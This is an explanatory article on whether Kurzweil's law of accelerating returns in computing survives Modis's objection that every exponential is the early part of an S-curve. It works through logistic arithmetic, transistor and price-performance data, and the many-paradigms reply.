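# The S-curve objection to accelerating returns after the end of Dennard scaling

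## What are exponentials, S-curves and the law of accelerating returns?

The law of accelerating returns is the claim that technology, and computing above all, advances at an increasing pace. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, the American inventor Ray Kurzweil (2001) argued that the computing power a fixed sum of money buys had grown exponentially for a century, with the growth rate itself rising, and would continue to do so through the next century. He predicted that this would lead to the Singularity, a period of change too fast for unaided humans to follow. Critics, including the physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis (2012) in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, answer that such growth is the early part of an S-curve, which starts like an exponential and later levels off at a ceiling. The dispute became more concrete after about 2005, when chip makers could no longer rely on Dennard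 scaling, the rule that smaller transistors run faster without giving off more heat per unit of chip area, and single processors stopped speeding up at the old rate.

### Two curves that start alike

A quantity grows exponentially when it grows by a constant factor in each unit of time. In symbols,

X(t) = X0 · e^(at)

where X0 is the value at time zero, a is the growth rate and e is about 2.718. The doubling time is ln 2 / a, or roughly 0.69 / a. It does not depend on X0, so the quantity takes as long to go from one to two as from a million to two million. Kurzweil illustrates this with the old story of the inventor who asks an emperor for one grain of rice on the first square of a chessboard, two on the second, four on the third and so on. Half the board comes to about 4 billion grains, the yield of one large field. The whole board comes to 18 million trillion. By his count in 2001, computers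 had been through slightly more than 32 doublings since the Second World War, which put them at the middle of the board.

Taking the logarithm of both sides gives ln X = ln X0 + at, a straight line with slope a. For this reason, charts of computing power usually have a logarithmic vertical axis, on which equal distances represent equal factors, so the step from 1 to 10 is as high as the step from 10 to 100. Steady exponential growth is a straight line on such a chart, and the line bends down if the growth rate falls or up if it rises. On an ordinary axis, every exponential looks flat for a long time and then steep, but the "knee" between the two parts is an artifact of the vertical scale and, as Modis points out, moves when that scale changes.

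The S-curve in this dispute is usually the logistic function, which the Belgian mathematician Pierre-François Verhulst devised in the nineteenth century for populations that run short of food or space:

X(t) = M / (1 + e^(−a(t − t0)))

Here M is the ceiling, t0 is the midpoint, when X reaches half of M, and a sets the steepness. The function follows from a law of growth. As Modis puts it, the rate of growth is proportional both to the growth already achieved and to the growth still to come, or dX/dt = a · X · (1 − X/M). While X is small beside M, the term in brackets is close to 1 and growth is nearly exponential. At the midpoint that term is one half, and X adds more per year than at any other time, but its percentage growth is already half of what it was at the start. Percentage growth declines from the beginning as penetration (the share of the ceiling reached) rises, so a logistic curve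 on a logarithmic chart bends downward throughout, though at first too slightly to see.

Modis plots an S-curve and an exponential to show how they diverge. The S-curve has a ceiling of 100, a midpoint at time 50 and a growth rate of 0.1. The exponential doubles every 6.9 time units, and the S-curve gets closer to it further back in time.

| Time | Exponential: 100 · e^(0.1(t − 50)) | S-curve: 100 / (1 + e^(−0.1(t − 50))) | Exponential divided by S-curve |
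|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.01 |
| 20 | 4.98 | 4.74 | 1.05 |
| 30 | 13.5 | 11.9 | 1.14 |
| 40 | 36.8 | 26.9 | 1.37 |
| 50 | 100 | 50 | 2.0 |
| 60 | 272 | 73 | 3.7 |
| 80 | 2,009 | 95 | 21 |

Over the first 20 units, the exponential and the S-curve both double almost three times and end up 5% apart, a gap that ordinary measurement error could hide. Thirty units later, the exponential is twice as high as the S-curve.

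The early part of an S-curve also gives very little information about its ceiling. Suppose the ceiling is 200 instead of 100 and the midpoint comes one doubling time later, at about time 57. This second curve also starts at 0.67, and at time 20 it has reached 4.86, compared with 4.74 for the first. Someone with only early data therefore cannot rule out a ceiling many times higher than the one a fit suggests. However, a ceiling twice as high delays the midpoint by only one doubling time, and a ceiling a thousand times as high delays it by about ten.

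### What Kurzweil's law states

Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns describes technology as an evolutionary process in which each generation of tools helps to build the next, so returns such as speed or cost-effectiveness grow exponentially. As the process becomes more effective, it attracts more resources, and the rate of growth itself then grows exponentially. In his account, each paradigm, or method of building computers, such as vacuum tubes or integrated circuits, follows an S-curve, and its improvement eventually levels off. A new paradigm then takes over, and the overall exponential growth continues.

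This is a larger claim than Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The law began with Gordon Moore (1965), who noted in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* that putting more components on a chip makes each one cheaper, until the growing share of faulty chips cancels the saving. In 1965 each component cost least when a chip held about 50. That number had been doubling roughly every year, and Moore expected it to reach 65,000 by 1975. In 1975 he slowed the forecast to a doubling every two years, as the Computer History Museum's *1965* recounts. For Kurzweil, Moore's law describes only the fifth paradigm of computing, after electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors. He expected it to end by 2019 and computing to keep growing afterward.

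The quantity in Kurzweil's law is price-performance. Kurzweil took 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century and plotted the instructions per second that $1,000 bought, in constant dollars. On a logarithmic chart the points did not form a straight line. They bent upward: the doubling time was three years between 1910 and 1950, two years between 1950 and 1966, and about one year by 2001. The US National Research Council's *A History of Computer Performance* (2011) calls his exact numbers open to debate but accepts that performance grew exponentially through the whole century. The formula that Kurzweil fitted to the data has an exponential inside the exponent:

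calculations per second per $1,000 = 10^(6 · 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

Kurzweil's curve implies a doubling time for price-performance of about 4.1 years in 1900, 1.2 years in 2000 and 0.9 years in 2023. Its growth speeds up relative to a plain exponential, whereas an S-curve's growth slows down. Price-performance would therefore fall behind his forecast even if its doubling time stayed constant.

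Kurzweil explains the rising growth rate by feedback. Let V be computing power per unit of cost, W the accumulated knowledge of how to build computers, and N spending on computing. V is proportional to W, and W increases at a rate proportional to N times V, the total computing power. If spending is constant, W and V grow exponentially at a fixed rate. If spending grows exponentially, their growth rate does too. Anders Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, finds it unclear why spending should follow a steady exponential independent of knowledge, since more knowledge would presumably enrich the economy that pays for the computers. With that link added, the equations give infinite values in a finite time. The record of 49 machines cannot show whether spending depends on knowledge, because it includes data on V but not N.

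### Four quantities

People who say that computing is still growing exponentially, or has stopped, may have any of four quantities in mind.

Moore's law describes growth in the number of transistors per chip. Our World in Data's *Moore's law has accurately predicted the progress in transistor counts* gives an average of 2,308 transistors per microprocessor in 1971 and 58.2 billion in 2021, a doubling every 2.03 years. More transistors let a chip do more work, but they do not by themselves make any single calculation finish sooner.

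Single-thread performance is the speed at which one processor core carries out a single sequence of instructions. It matters for every program that can't be split into parts that run side by side. According to the National Research Council, it improved by more than 50% a year on standard test programs until about 2004, and much more slowly afterwards. Shape of Code's *Relative performance of computers since the 1990s* (2026), a software-engineering blog's analysis of average desktop-like machines, gives a lower rate of 26% a year in the 1990s and dates the slowdown to around 2007. By its figures, the first tenfold gain after 1992 took ten years and the second took twenty. Both sources place the slowdown in the mid-2000s, but transistor counts kept doubling. Karl Rupp, in *42 Years of Microprocessor Trend Data*, found that the counts were still growing exponentially. He attributed the remaining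 gains on the single-thread test mainly to compilers, the programs that translate software into machine instructions, which had become able to spread the work out automatically.

Calculations per dollar, or price-performance, can rise even when chips become more expensive. According to the research group Epoch AI, Nvidia's GB300 chip costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016 but is roughly 200 times as fast, so a dollar buys about 37 times as much computing. For all the AI chips sold between 2023 and 2025, Epoch AI's *chip performance per dollar* estimates growth of 49% a year after inflation, a doubling every 1.7 years, with a plausible range of 36% to 66%. The estimate uses the peak speeds on manufacturers' specification sheets, which real programs seldom reach. It also covers only three years, and nearly all of the gain came in the second half of that period.

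The total compute used is the number of calculations that someone carries out for a purpose, such as training an AI model. Developers can increase it by buying more chips or running them for longer, even if the chips don't improve. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown 5-fold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. Better price-performance accounts for a factor of about 1.5 a year. Most of the rest comes from higher spending, as the cost of training has been rising 3.5-fold a year.

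Price-performance and total computing power can diverge within a few months. According to Epoch AI, the computing power that a dollar bought in AI chips rose by only 6% a year from the start of 2023 to the middle of 2024. Yet the total computing power of the chips sold per quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, because buyers spent far more. Kurzweil's law concerns price-performance, so a chart of that quantity from this period would seem to refute him, even though a chart of total compute would seem to support him.

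### Why the shape of the curve matters

Kurzweil used his curve to predict dates for machine intelligence. He estimated the capacity of a human brain at 2 × 10^16 calculations per second, from 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second in each connection. By his formula, $1,000 would buy that much capacity around 2023, and the capacity of 10 billion brains, his figure for the whole human race, around 2049. He thought human-level intelligence would require software as well as this hardware, but he expected machines to surpass human intelligence as soon as they matched it. He also argued that an error of several powers of ten in the brain estimate would move the dates by only a few years. That holds as long as the curve keeps steepening. His formula predicts growth by a factor of 10 billion in the 26 years between the two dates. At a constant 49% a year,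 the recent rate for AI chips, the same growth would take 58 years. If growth instead follows an S-curve that levels off before reaching that factor, $1,000 will never buy the capacity of 10 billion brains.

### Chronology

- **1965:** Gordon Moore forecasts that the number of components on a chip will double every year for at least ten years.
- **1974:** Robert Dennard and colleagues publish their scaling rule, which guided processor design for three decades, according to *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026).
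- **2001:** Ray Kurzweil publishes his essay on the law of accelerating returns.
- **2002:** Theodore Modis fits a logistic curve to turning points in the history of the universe, life and technology. The fit, as Sandberg reports, places the present about halfway through that history.
- **About 2005:** Dennard scaling breaks down. Heat limits any further rise in clock frequency, and designers turn to chips with several cores, as *A 20-Year Retrospective on Power and Thermal Modeling and Management* (2025) describes.
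- **2012:** Modis argues in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* that Moore's law is itself an S-curve nearing its end.
- **2026:** Nvidia presents Rubin, a graphics processor with 336 billion transistors, as reported in SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia debuts Rubin chip with 336B transistors and 50 petaflops* (2026). In November Epoch AI puts the growth in the computing power of AI chips sold per quarter at 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

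## Why did Modis and others say that every exponential is the start of an S-curve?

In 2005 *Technological Forecasting and Social Change* asked Modis, a member of its editorial board, to review Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*. In his review, *The Singularity Myth* (2006), Modis accuses Kurzweil of relying on a mathematical function where a forecaster needs a natural law. An exponential may fit the data so far, but the fit gives no reason to expect the pattern to last. Modis holds that all natural growth follows the logistic law.

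Modis's standard case is rabbits in a fenced field. More rabbits have more young, but they also leave less grass. Sales of a new product behave in much the same way, since every owner spreads the word but only people who don't yet own the product can buy it. Modis also applies the law to epidemics, rumours and new technologies. In the 2006 review he extends it to explosions, which also have a beginning, a peak and an end, and writes that "nothing in nature follows a pure exponential."

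The argument is strong for anything that grows by using up a finite stock, because such growth cannot stay exponential forever. Sandberg notes that even settling other planets would not sustain exponential growth, because the volume of space that travellers can reach grows at most with the cube of time, and every exponential eventually overtakes a cube. He finds the case less clear for knowledge, since physics sets only a very loose limit on the information a region of space can hold. Knowledge would follow a logistic curve if there were a finite number of useful facts and each discovery made the next one harder.

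The claim that growth will end along a logistic curve goes further than the claim that it will end, because it requires a ceiling that stays fixed during the growth. Engineers can sometimes raise the ceiling on a technology, unlike rabbits, which can't enlarge their field. Growth can also end in a crash or continue at a lower rate.

Modis had a separate explanation for the upward bend in Kurzweil's chart of price-performance. He treated processor performance as a rising logistic, processor cost as a falling one, and price-performance as performance divided by cost. On a logarithmic chart, a falling logistic starts flat and then steepens, so dividing by it can make the ratio bend upward for a while. However, price-performance levels off only if cost has a floor above zero, because the inverse of a logistic that falls toward zero keeps growing exponentially.

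### From the shape of the curve to its ceiling

A ceiling a trillion times above today's level would hardly trouble Kurzweil, so Modis needed an estimate of its height. He began with the gap between an S-curve and its matching exponential, the one that it merges with far back in time. Let p be the penetration, X/M, and write u for e^(a(t − t0)). The exponential is then M · u and the S-curve is M · u/(1 + u), which gives p = u/(1 + u) and therefore u = p/(1 − p). As a share of the S-curve's current value, the gap is

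(M · u − X) / X = u = p / (1 − p)

| Penetration, p | Exponential exceeds S-curve by p/(1 − p) | Ceiling divided by present level, 1/p |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.0% | 100 |
| 3% | 3.1% | 33 |
| 7% | 7.5% | 14 |
| 10% | 11.1% | 10 |
| 13% | 14.9% | 7.7 |
| 20% | 25% | 5 |
| 50% | 100% | 2 |

Modis's table covers penetrations from 10% to 50%. His text describes the gap between the exponential and the S-curve as a fraction of the ceiling, but his figures, like those here, are fractions of the current value. As a fraction of the ceiling, the gap at 13% penetration would be only about 2%.

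Modis judges that most people would notice a gap of 15% between an S-curve and an exponential. A process that still looks exponential has therefore reached at most 13% of its ceiling, so the ceiling is at least about seven times the present level. It could be much higher, because a process at 1% of its ceiling, or at a millionth, looks even more like an exponential.

The upper limit on remaining growth comes from an analogy that Modis calls infant mortality. A tree seedling below a tenth of its final height can be eaten by rabbits or stepped on. Modis argues that a process below 10% of its final size likewise cannot have a serious impact on society. Together, the two limits give the result in Modis's abstract *There Will Be No Singularity*, which is that any trend that looks exponential today and seems about to become explosive can still grow by a factor of 7 to 10.

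The analogy fails for microchips. The average microprocessor held 58.2 billion transistors in 2021, so the ceiling is at least that high, and chips with fewer than 5.8 billion were below 10% of it. With a doubling every two years, the average chip passed that mark around 2014. The infant-mortality rule would wrongly imply that microprocessors had no serious impact on society before then. A chip's capabilities depend on how many transistors it has, not on how many later chips will have.

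### Where is the knee?

Kurzweil wrote that several trends were nearing the "knee" of their curves, where growth becomes explosive. Modis objected that "exponential patterns do not have knees", but he kept the word for the moment when a process that still looks exponential begins to affect society very seriously. He called this definition subjective and used three historical cases to find out how far below the S-curve's ceiling such moments occur.

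| Case | Knee as a share of the ceiling, 2006 | Knee as a share of the ceiling, 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| US oil production, cumulative | 10% | 7% |
| World population | 8% or 28% | 8% |
| Transistors per microprocessor | about 3% | 11% to 12.5% |
| Modis's limit on the growth left after the knee | less than 100-fold | at most 14-fold |

Modis's best example is US oil production. From 1859 to 1951, an exponential fitted cumulative production about as well as a logistic did, even though production had reached about 20% of its ceiling by 1951. In the 2012 chapter, Modis put the knee of the curve in the early 1930s, when cars had replaced almost all horses in personal transport. Cumulative production was then 7% of the ceiling, which is the source of his factor of 14.

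The population figures depend on when one thinks the explosion began. In 2006 Modis preferred about 1950, when 2.5 billion people made up 28% of a projected ceiling of 9 billion. He also noted that some historians date it to the seventeenth century, when about 700 million people made up 8%. In the 2012 chapter he kept only the 8% figure. For transistors, he took the ceiling from estimates of how long Moore's law would last. In 2006 he used five more doublings, which would raise the count at most 32-fold and put the knee at 3% of the ceiling. In 2012 he used three more, which would raise it at most 8-fold and put the knee at 12.5%.

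All these percentages require a known ceiling. Modis could estimate one for oil and population because both curves had already bent. For transistors, he had to assume the remaining growth to calculate the penetration, p, because headroom is 1/p. The transistor case therefore can't serve as evidence of how much growth remains.

The date of the knee matters just as much. In the 2006 review, Modis placed it in the present when discussing evolutionary milestones, but in 2045 when discussing supercomputers. Under Kurzweil's 2001 formula, price-performance grows about 50 trillion-fold between 2005 and 2045. If it grows only another 100-fold after 2045, that limits what happens after the Singularity but does not prevent it.

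World population also shows how much a fitted ceiling depends on the data. Modis's logistic curve for the twentieth century, with yearly figures from 1950, levels off near 9 billion. When he fitted one to population since the birth of Christ, in 50-year steps, the ceiling was 1.75 trillion, to be reached by 2700, with an uncertainty of up to 75%. These steps are too coarse to show the recent slowdown. Modis does not dismiss the larger number. He cites a calculation by the Italian physicist Cesare Marchetti that the Earth could support a trillion people, and allows that further S-curves might follow the present one.

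### Car deaths, AIDS and Windows

Several of Modis's other examples concern trends that society wants to restrain. Deaths in US car accidents rose exponentially until the mid-1920s, levelled off at about 24 per 100,000 people a year, and stayed near that rate for some sixty years while the number of cars kept growing. He takes this as a sign that society regulates runaway trends without anyone planning it. But people pay to increase computing power, so a stable death rate is weak evidence of where computing will level off.

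Modis's AIDS example is better evidence for the method because he made the forecast in advance. He fitted a logistic curve to US data up to 1988 and predicted that AIDS would level off at 2.3% of all deaths, with growth almost complete by 1994. In the following years the share stayed close to the curve until better drugs reduced it. This shows that a logistic can forecast well once the data include enough of the bend.

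The Windows example is weaker because it relies on release dates, which also reflect Microsoft's marketing and delays and don't measure what the software can do. Modis measured the time between releases of the operating system and found the longest gap after Windows XP. The next gap was 57% as long, and the one after that would be 53% as long if Windows 8 appeared in 2012. His theory was that the S-curves within a larger S-curve become shorter again after its midpoint, so he inferred that Windows technology would by then be 69% to 80% exhausted.

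In a reply printed with Modis's chapter, Kurzweil called GDP, car accidents, AIDS and population irrelevant because none of them is an information technology. He added that he had made the same point about S-curves himself. He had made it about individual paradigms, but it is unclear how much of the objection he accepts.

### Three claims in one objection

The sentence "every exponential is the start of an S-curve" can mean that growth must eventually end, that it is about to slow, or that the envelope curve traced by a succession of S-curves also levels off. Modis holds all three views, while other critics often hold only one or two. Each view needs its own evidence.

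Hardly anyone denies that exponential growth must end. In *Keynote Transcript*, Moore (2003) told a conference of chip designers that "no physical quantity can continue to change exponentially forever." The chip industry's revenue had grown by 14% a year for 35 years, and when Moore extended the line, it met the output of the whole world economy in 2017. Comparing a trend with an outside limit like this is a sounder way to find a ceiling than estimating it from the curve itself. Yet Moore did not expect an imminent halt, and he told the engineers, "Your job is delaying forever." He had once thought that chip features could not shrink below one micron, and later that the limit was a quarter of a micron, but by 2003 factories were working at 0.09 microns. He expected about another decade of progress and then a gradual slowing.

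Derek de Solla Price, a historian who pioneered the statistical study of science, had used the same kind of outside limit forty years earlier. The number of scientists had grown by five powers of ten, and he wrote that two more would mean "two scientists for every man, woman, child, and dog" (quoted in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Derek J. de Solla Price*). In *Regular Patterns in the Organization of Science*, Price (1965) explained the exponential by the way existing papers lead to new ones. An average paper receives one citation a year, and each new paper cites about twelve others, so the literature grows by about 8% a year. Price also thought that the slowdown had already begun. Since about 1950, growth in the United States, the Soviet Union and several European countries had fallen further and further short of the old rate.

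Price calculated that growth goes from free to saturated in about three doubling times, whatever the height of the ceiling. On a logistic curve, three doubling times take growth from one ninth of the ceiling to one half. With a doubling time of 10 to 15 years, he expected the old pattern to break down in the leading countries between about 1980 and 1995, while poorer countries kept world science growing. World output did keep growing. Bornmann, Haunschild and Mutz (2020), in *Growth rates of modern science*, combined four databases of publications up to 2018 and found average growth of 4.1% a year since the beginnings of modern science, a doubling every 17.3 years. A model with five periods of different growth rates fitted best, so even this long exponential was uneven. Because the study counts world output, it doesn't show whether Price was right about the leading countries.

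The physicist Jonathan Huebner went further and argued that technology as a whole was close to its ceiling. In *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation* (2005), he took 7,198 important events in science and technology since the end of the Dark Ages from a published list and divided the number per year by world population. This rate of innovation per person peaked in the nineteenth century. The bell curve he fitted, adjusted for population growth, peaks in 1873. By adding up the innovations under the curve, he estimated that technology was at 85% of its limit in 2004 and would reach 90% in 2018 and 95% in 2038.

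Huebner found a decline in innovations per person. The total number of innovations was higher in the twentieth century than in the nineteenth, but population grew faster. The 85% also follows from his choice of a bell curve, which has a finite area. If the rate fell more slowly, the total could grow without limit. His second set of data, US patents per head, fits a bell curve less neatly. *Creative Accounting* (Bailey, 2005) reports that the rate halved between 1915 and 1985 but was back to 75% of its peak by 1999. Huebner offered another possible explanation for the decline, that inventors were approaching the limits of the human brain. In that case, artificial intelligence, which he listed among the inventions that might reverse the decline, could raise that limit.

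Plebe and Perconti (2011), in *The slowdown hypothesis*, predict a slowdown without relying on an S-curve. They argue that each success in simulating a part of the mind reveals how complex the rest is, and so slows further progress. Researchers found the cells that detect simple visual features in 1959 and later modelled them successfully, but this stage turned out to be the easiest part of vision. The linguist Jeffrey Elman's small neural network learned some syntax and word meaning in 1990, and Plebe and Perconti saw nothing comparable in the next twenty years. They admit that they have no conclusive argument that the effect is intrinsic to AI. Large language models have since gone beyond Elman's network, which suggests that the slowdown Plebe and Perconti saw in language was a pause.

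The strongest argument against Kurzweil is that the envelope curve is also an S-curve, since he already grants that each paradigm levels off. Modis points to the discovery of the chemical elements, which came in four waves, and the building of Italy's railways, which came in three. In each case the waves add up to a larger S-curve. Sandberg reports a similar finding by D. J. LePoire, who fitted logistic curves to the subfields of physics and put the midpoint of physics as a whole at 1925. These examples show that an envelope can saturate, but not whether the envelope of computing will do so soon. Kurzweil accepts part of the burden of proof in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, where he says that whoever extends an exponential must make sure that the paradigms behind it are available and "will not saturate".

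### Kurzweil's reply on resources

Kurzweil had already answered the argument from finite resources, which he called "The Criticism from Malthus", in a chapter of his 2005 book. Alan reprints the chapter in *Responses to contrarianism in AI (luddites, pessimists, and victims of negativity bias)*. Kurzweil grants that rabbits in Australia multiply only until the land can feed no more, and that information technology will reach a limit too. But he places that limit far beyond the level at which machines transform society, because computing a bit takes so little matter and energy.

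Kurzweil concludes that computation has physical limits, "but they're not very limiting." His estimate starts from one kilogram of matter, which contains about 10^25 atoms and could store about 10^27 bits. If each bit can change state 10^15 times a second, the kilogram performs 10^42 calculations per second, which he estimates is 10^16 times the power of all biological brains together. A computer that ran hot could do up to 10^8 times more, and the matter and energy of the solar system could support at least 10^70 calculations per second. To keep the kilogram cool, he relies on reversible logic, a design that recovers the energy of each step instead of releasing it as heat. He also calculates that 0.03% of the sunlight reaching the Earth would supply the 30 trillion watts that he expected the world to need in 2030.

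Kurzweil expected the trends to continue "at least through this next century", but his own formula implies an earlier limit. In the 2001 version, $1,000 buys 10^42 calculations per second in about 2078. If $1,000 then pays for roughly a kilogram of computer, price-performance reaches the limit for cold machines at that point, though still three decades after 2045, his date for the Singularity. Using more of the solar system would raise total computing power, but not by itself what a dollar buys. At the recent rate of improvement for AI chips, going from 10^16 to 10^42 calculations per second per $1,000 would take 150 years.

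If Kurzweil is right that computing can still improve trillions of times over, the S-curve given by Modis's formula currently differs from an exponential by less than one part in a trillion. No record of past computers could reveal so small a difference, so the dispute would depend on which limit computing meets first.

Huebner expects technology to reach economic limits well before physical ones. His example is a canal across the continental United States, which would break no law of physics but would never pay for itself. Modis argues that demand is also limited. He predicts that computing will fall at least 25 powers of ten short of Kurzweil's ultimate figure of 10^50 operations per second, mostly because people will no longer want more, just as they stopped asking for thinner pocket calculators.

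## What is the many-paradigms reply, and under what conditions does it work?

Each known way of building computers stops improving long before it nears the physical limits, so the distance to those limits doesn't guarantee that computing will keep growing. Kurzweil's many-paradigms reply is that each paradigm, including Moore's law, follows an S-curve, but a succession of paradigms keeps overall growth exponential.

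### Five paradigms and four handovers

Kurzweil traces the succession through well-known machines. Electromechanical calculators processed the US census of 1890. Relays, which are electromagnetic switches, drove a British codebreaking machine in the Second World War. Vacuum tubes, which switch a current without moving parts, ran the computer that CBS television used to predict Eisenhower's election. Separate transistors came next, in the computers used for the first space launches, and then integrated circuits, which put many transistors on one chip.

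In the Computer History Museum's *Ray Kurzweil Interview* (2009), Kurzweil says engineers made vacuum tubes smaller every year until they could no longer shrink them and keep the vacuum inside. Tubes had reached their limit, but the transistor worked on a different principle and needed no vacuum. In Edge's *ONE HALF AN ARGUMENT*, he argues that the pressure to find a successor grows as the current paradigm's limits become apparent. At the *INFORMATION TECHNOLOGY SYMPOSIUM* (2000), he counted at least twenty candidates to follow Moore's law and favoured three-dimensional circuits, but said nobody could be sure which would prevail.

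Kurzweil also argues that the succession of paradigms should not run out of resources as rabbits do. In his 2001 account, a single paradigm uses up something finite, such as the room left for shrinking a component, but the wider process draws on two "relatively unbounded" resources: the tools that each stage provides for the next, such as chip-design software, and the variety of human ingenuity and market conditions. Nobody can measure either resource, so his argument includes no estimate of how long they will last.

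Kurzweil's chart covers 49 machines but only four handovers between paradigms, so it is weaker historical evidence than it appears. All four handovers had begun by about 1958, the date he gives for the integrated circuit. By his formula, integrated circuits account for about 8 of the 14 powers of ten that price-performance gained between 1900 and 2000, so more than half of the growth took place within one paradigm. Computing is also a favourable case, since people study it because it kept growing.

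The changes in the growth rate don't match the five paradigms either. *What Next?*, a 1999 paper on research goals for computing, gives a doubling time for performance per price of seven years from 1890 to 1960, 2.3 years from 1955 to 1985, and one year after that. Growth continued at one steady rate through calculators, relays and tubes, while the last speed-up came with denser chips, in the middle of Kurzweil's fifth paradigm. A new paradigm is evidently neither necessary nor sufficient for a change in the growth rate.

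### How the feedback model works

Kurzweil supports the historical pattern with his feedback model, which links computing power per unit of cost, V, to accumulated knowledge, W. With constant spending, it reduces to

dW/dt = c · W, so W = W0 · e^(ct)

where c is a constant. If spending, N, grows as N0 · e^(gt), the equation becomes dW/dt = c · N · W and its solution is

W = W0 · exp[(c · N0 / g) · (e^(gt) − 1)]

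The exponent now contains an exponential. The solution printed in Kurzweil's essay instead raises a number to a multiple of t and then raises the result to another multiple of t. That makes the exponent proportional to t², so the growth rate rises only linearly. This slip doesn't harm his argument, because the equations do give the double exponential he wanted.

Kurzweil calls his assumption that V is proportional to W conservative, because independent innovations multiply each other's effects. For example, a better circuit design and a better processor layout each raise speed by their own factor. His assumption about learning is less cautious, because it implies that a given amount of computing always adds the same amount of knowledge, however much people already know.

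Suppose instead that discoveries get harder, so that dW/dt = c · N · W^φ with φ below 1. For φ = ½ and constant spending, knowledge eventually grows only as the square of time, and its doubling time keeps lengthening. If spending grows exponentially at rate g, knowledge eventually grows exponentially at rate g/(1 − φ), which is twice the growth rate of spending for φ = ½, but only for as long as spending keeps growing exponentially. With φ above 1, knowledge becomes infinite in a finite time. Kurzweil's model has φ = 1, the boundary between these cases, and the essay gives no measurement of φ.

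The equations also don't represent paradigms, ceilings or the handover from one paradigm to the next. They describe smooth growth, as though a successor were always ready. Feedback may explain why engineers would search faster for the next paradigm, but it doesn't show that one exists.

*On Phenomenology of Complex Scientific Systems* (2011) explains exponential progress without any such feedback. In many fields, engineers set each new goal as a multiple of what they have already achieved. After n steps that each multiply performance by x, the total gain is x^n, which is exponential in time if the steps come at regular intervals. On this view, the growth continues as long as engineers can find further steps of the same size.

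### The arithmetic of succession

Let each paradigm raise the ceiling by a factor F, and let a new one arrive every T years. The envelope curve then has a doubling time of

T · ln 2 / ln F

If each paradigm brings a 100-fold gain and a new one arrives every 15 years, the envelope doubles every 2.3 years. If a new one arrives every 25 years, it doubles every 3.8 years. These round numbers are close to the historical ones. In the interview at the Computer History Museum, Kurzweil said computing per dollar had grown a trillion-fold over the previous century. Spread evenly over five paradigms, that is a gain of about 250-fold every 20 years, or a doubling every 2.5 years.

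The overall curve across paradigms can be exponential over a century and still contain long stalls. Suppose each paradigm doubles performance every year until it has used up its 100-fold gain, which takes 6.6 years. If successors arrive every 15 years, progress stops for more than eight years after each burst, but the long-run doubling time is still 2.3 years. Neither a stall of several years nor a few years of rapid growth is therefore enough to settle whether the reply is correct.

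The result changes if the gains get smaller. In the following example each paradigm brings the square root of the previous gain.

| Paradigm | Its own gain | Total gain so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 3.2 | 3,162 |
| 4 | 1.8 | 5,623 |
| 5 | 1.3 | 7,499 |
| 6 | 1.15 | 8,660 |
| All later ones together | 1.15 | 10,000 |

Successive paradigms multiply the total by ten to the power of 2, 1, ½, ¼ and so on. These exponents add up to 4, so the total never passes 10,000, however many paradigms arrive. The amount each paradigm adds rises until the fourth and then falls. If the paradigms arrive at regular intervals, the envelope of their curves is also an S-curve.

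Shrinking gains do not always produce a ceiling, though. If the nth gain is the nth root of 100, the gains are 100, 10, 4.6, 3.2 and so on, and the total gain has no upper limit. It passes 10,000 with the fourth paradigm and reaches about 700,000 with the tenth. This is far slower than exponential growth, since ten 100-fold gains would have given 10^20. This sequence and the earlier one begin with the same two gains, and their third gains are 4.6 and 3.2 respectively. It would be hard to tell them apart using rough figures for only four or five paradigms.

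Performance can approach a ceiling without slowing down if paradigms get shorter as their gains shrink. With the gains in the table, if each paradigm lasts half as long as the one before (15 years, 7.5 years, 3.75 years and so on), the envelope doubles every 2.3 years until it reaches 10,000 after 30 years and stops. A chart of performance would not reveal the approaching ceiling, but a record of the separate paradigms would show their gains and lifetimes shrinking.

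### Modis's fractal rejoinder

Modis looks for shrinking lifetimes. He writes that Kurzweil seems unaware of the "fractal aspect" of growth, meaning that a large S-curve breaks up into smaller ones, which may break up further. The smaller curves lengthen until the large one reaches its midpoint and then shorten, as in his Windows example. Modis worked out this relation in *Fractal aspects of natural growth* (1994), using the Digital Equipment Corporation's computer sales as a numerical example.

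| Life cycle, relative to the longest | Share of the ceiling, before the midpoint | Share of the ceiling, after the midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.70 | 31% | 69% |
| 0.41 | 20% | 80% |
| 0.30 | 13% | 87% |
| 0.20 | 5% | 95% |
| 0.17 | 3% | 97% |

Modis imagines a worker who loads boxes at a computer factory and notices that the product names change three times as often as they used to. The worker could conclude that the technology behind the products is about 87% exhausted.

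That conclusion holds only if each new product adds no more than the table supposes. If every generation brings the same percentage gain as the last, shorter life cycles mean faster growth. Kurzweil interprets shorter life cycles this way and estimates that the time between paradigm shifts halves every decade. The worker would have to know how much better each new computer was, as well as how soon it arrived.

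The table gives no sign of saturation when applied to Kurzweil's own dates. Separate transistors appeared around 1947 and integrated circuits around 1958, 11 years later. Kurzweil expected chips to keep shrinking until 2019, 61 years after that. The life cycles were getting longer, which in Modis's scheme happens in the first half of the envelope. Only a successor with a shorter life cycle could show that the midpoint had passed.

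The fractal idea also has no top level, so if it is right, the envelope of computing may be a single step in a larger one. Modis allows for this when he writes that a new sequence of S-curves may slowly begin around 2030, after a lull of about 20 years. His disagreement with Kurzweil over the envelope is then partly about how long the pauses last.

In *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, Modis (2007) states that using the curve requires a well-defined "species" that can multiply and a limited niche for it to fill. The transistor count of a chip nearly meets these conditions. "Computing" from relays to chips is a less stable species because its working principle changed several times. Modis also cautions that all fitting programs tend to put the ceiling too low, and reports that his own forecast for American Nobel laureates was 18% too low after ten years.

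An argument in Modis's paper helps Kurzweil. When marketers objected that a competitor might launch a powerful new product, Modis replied that competitors had done so many times before, so the trend already included such events. By the same reasoning, a century-long record of price-performance already includes paradigm shifts, and a forecast based on it should include more of them. A curve fitted to transistor counts since 1971 includes no such shifts, because the whole series lies within one paradigm.

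### Must the envelope level off soon?

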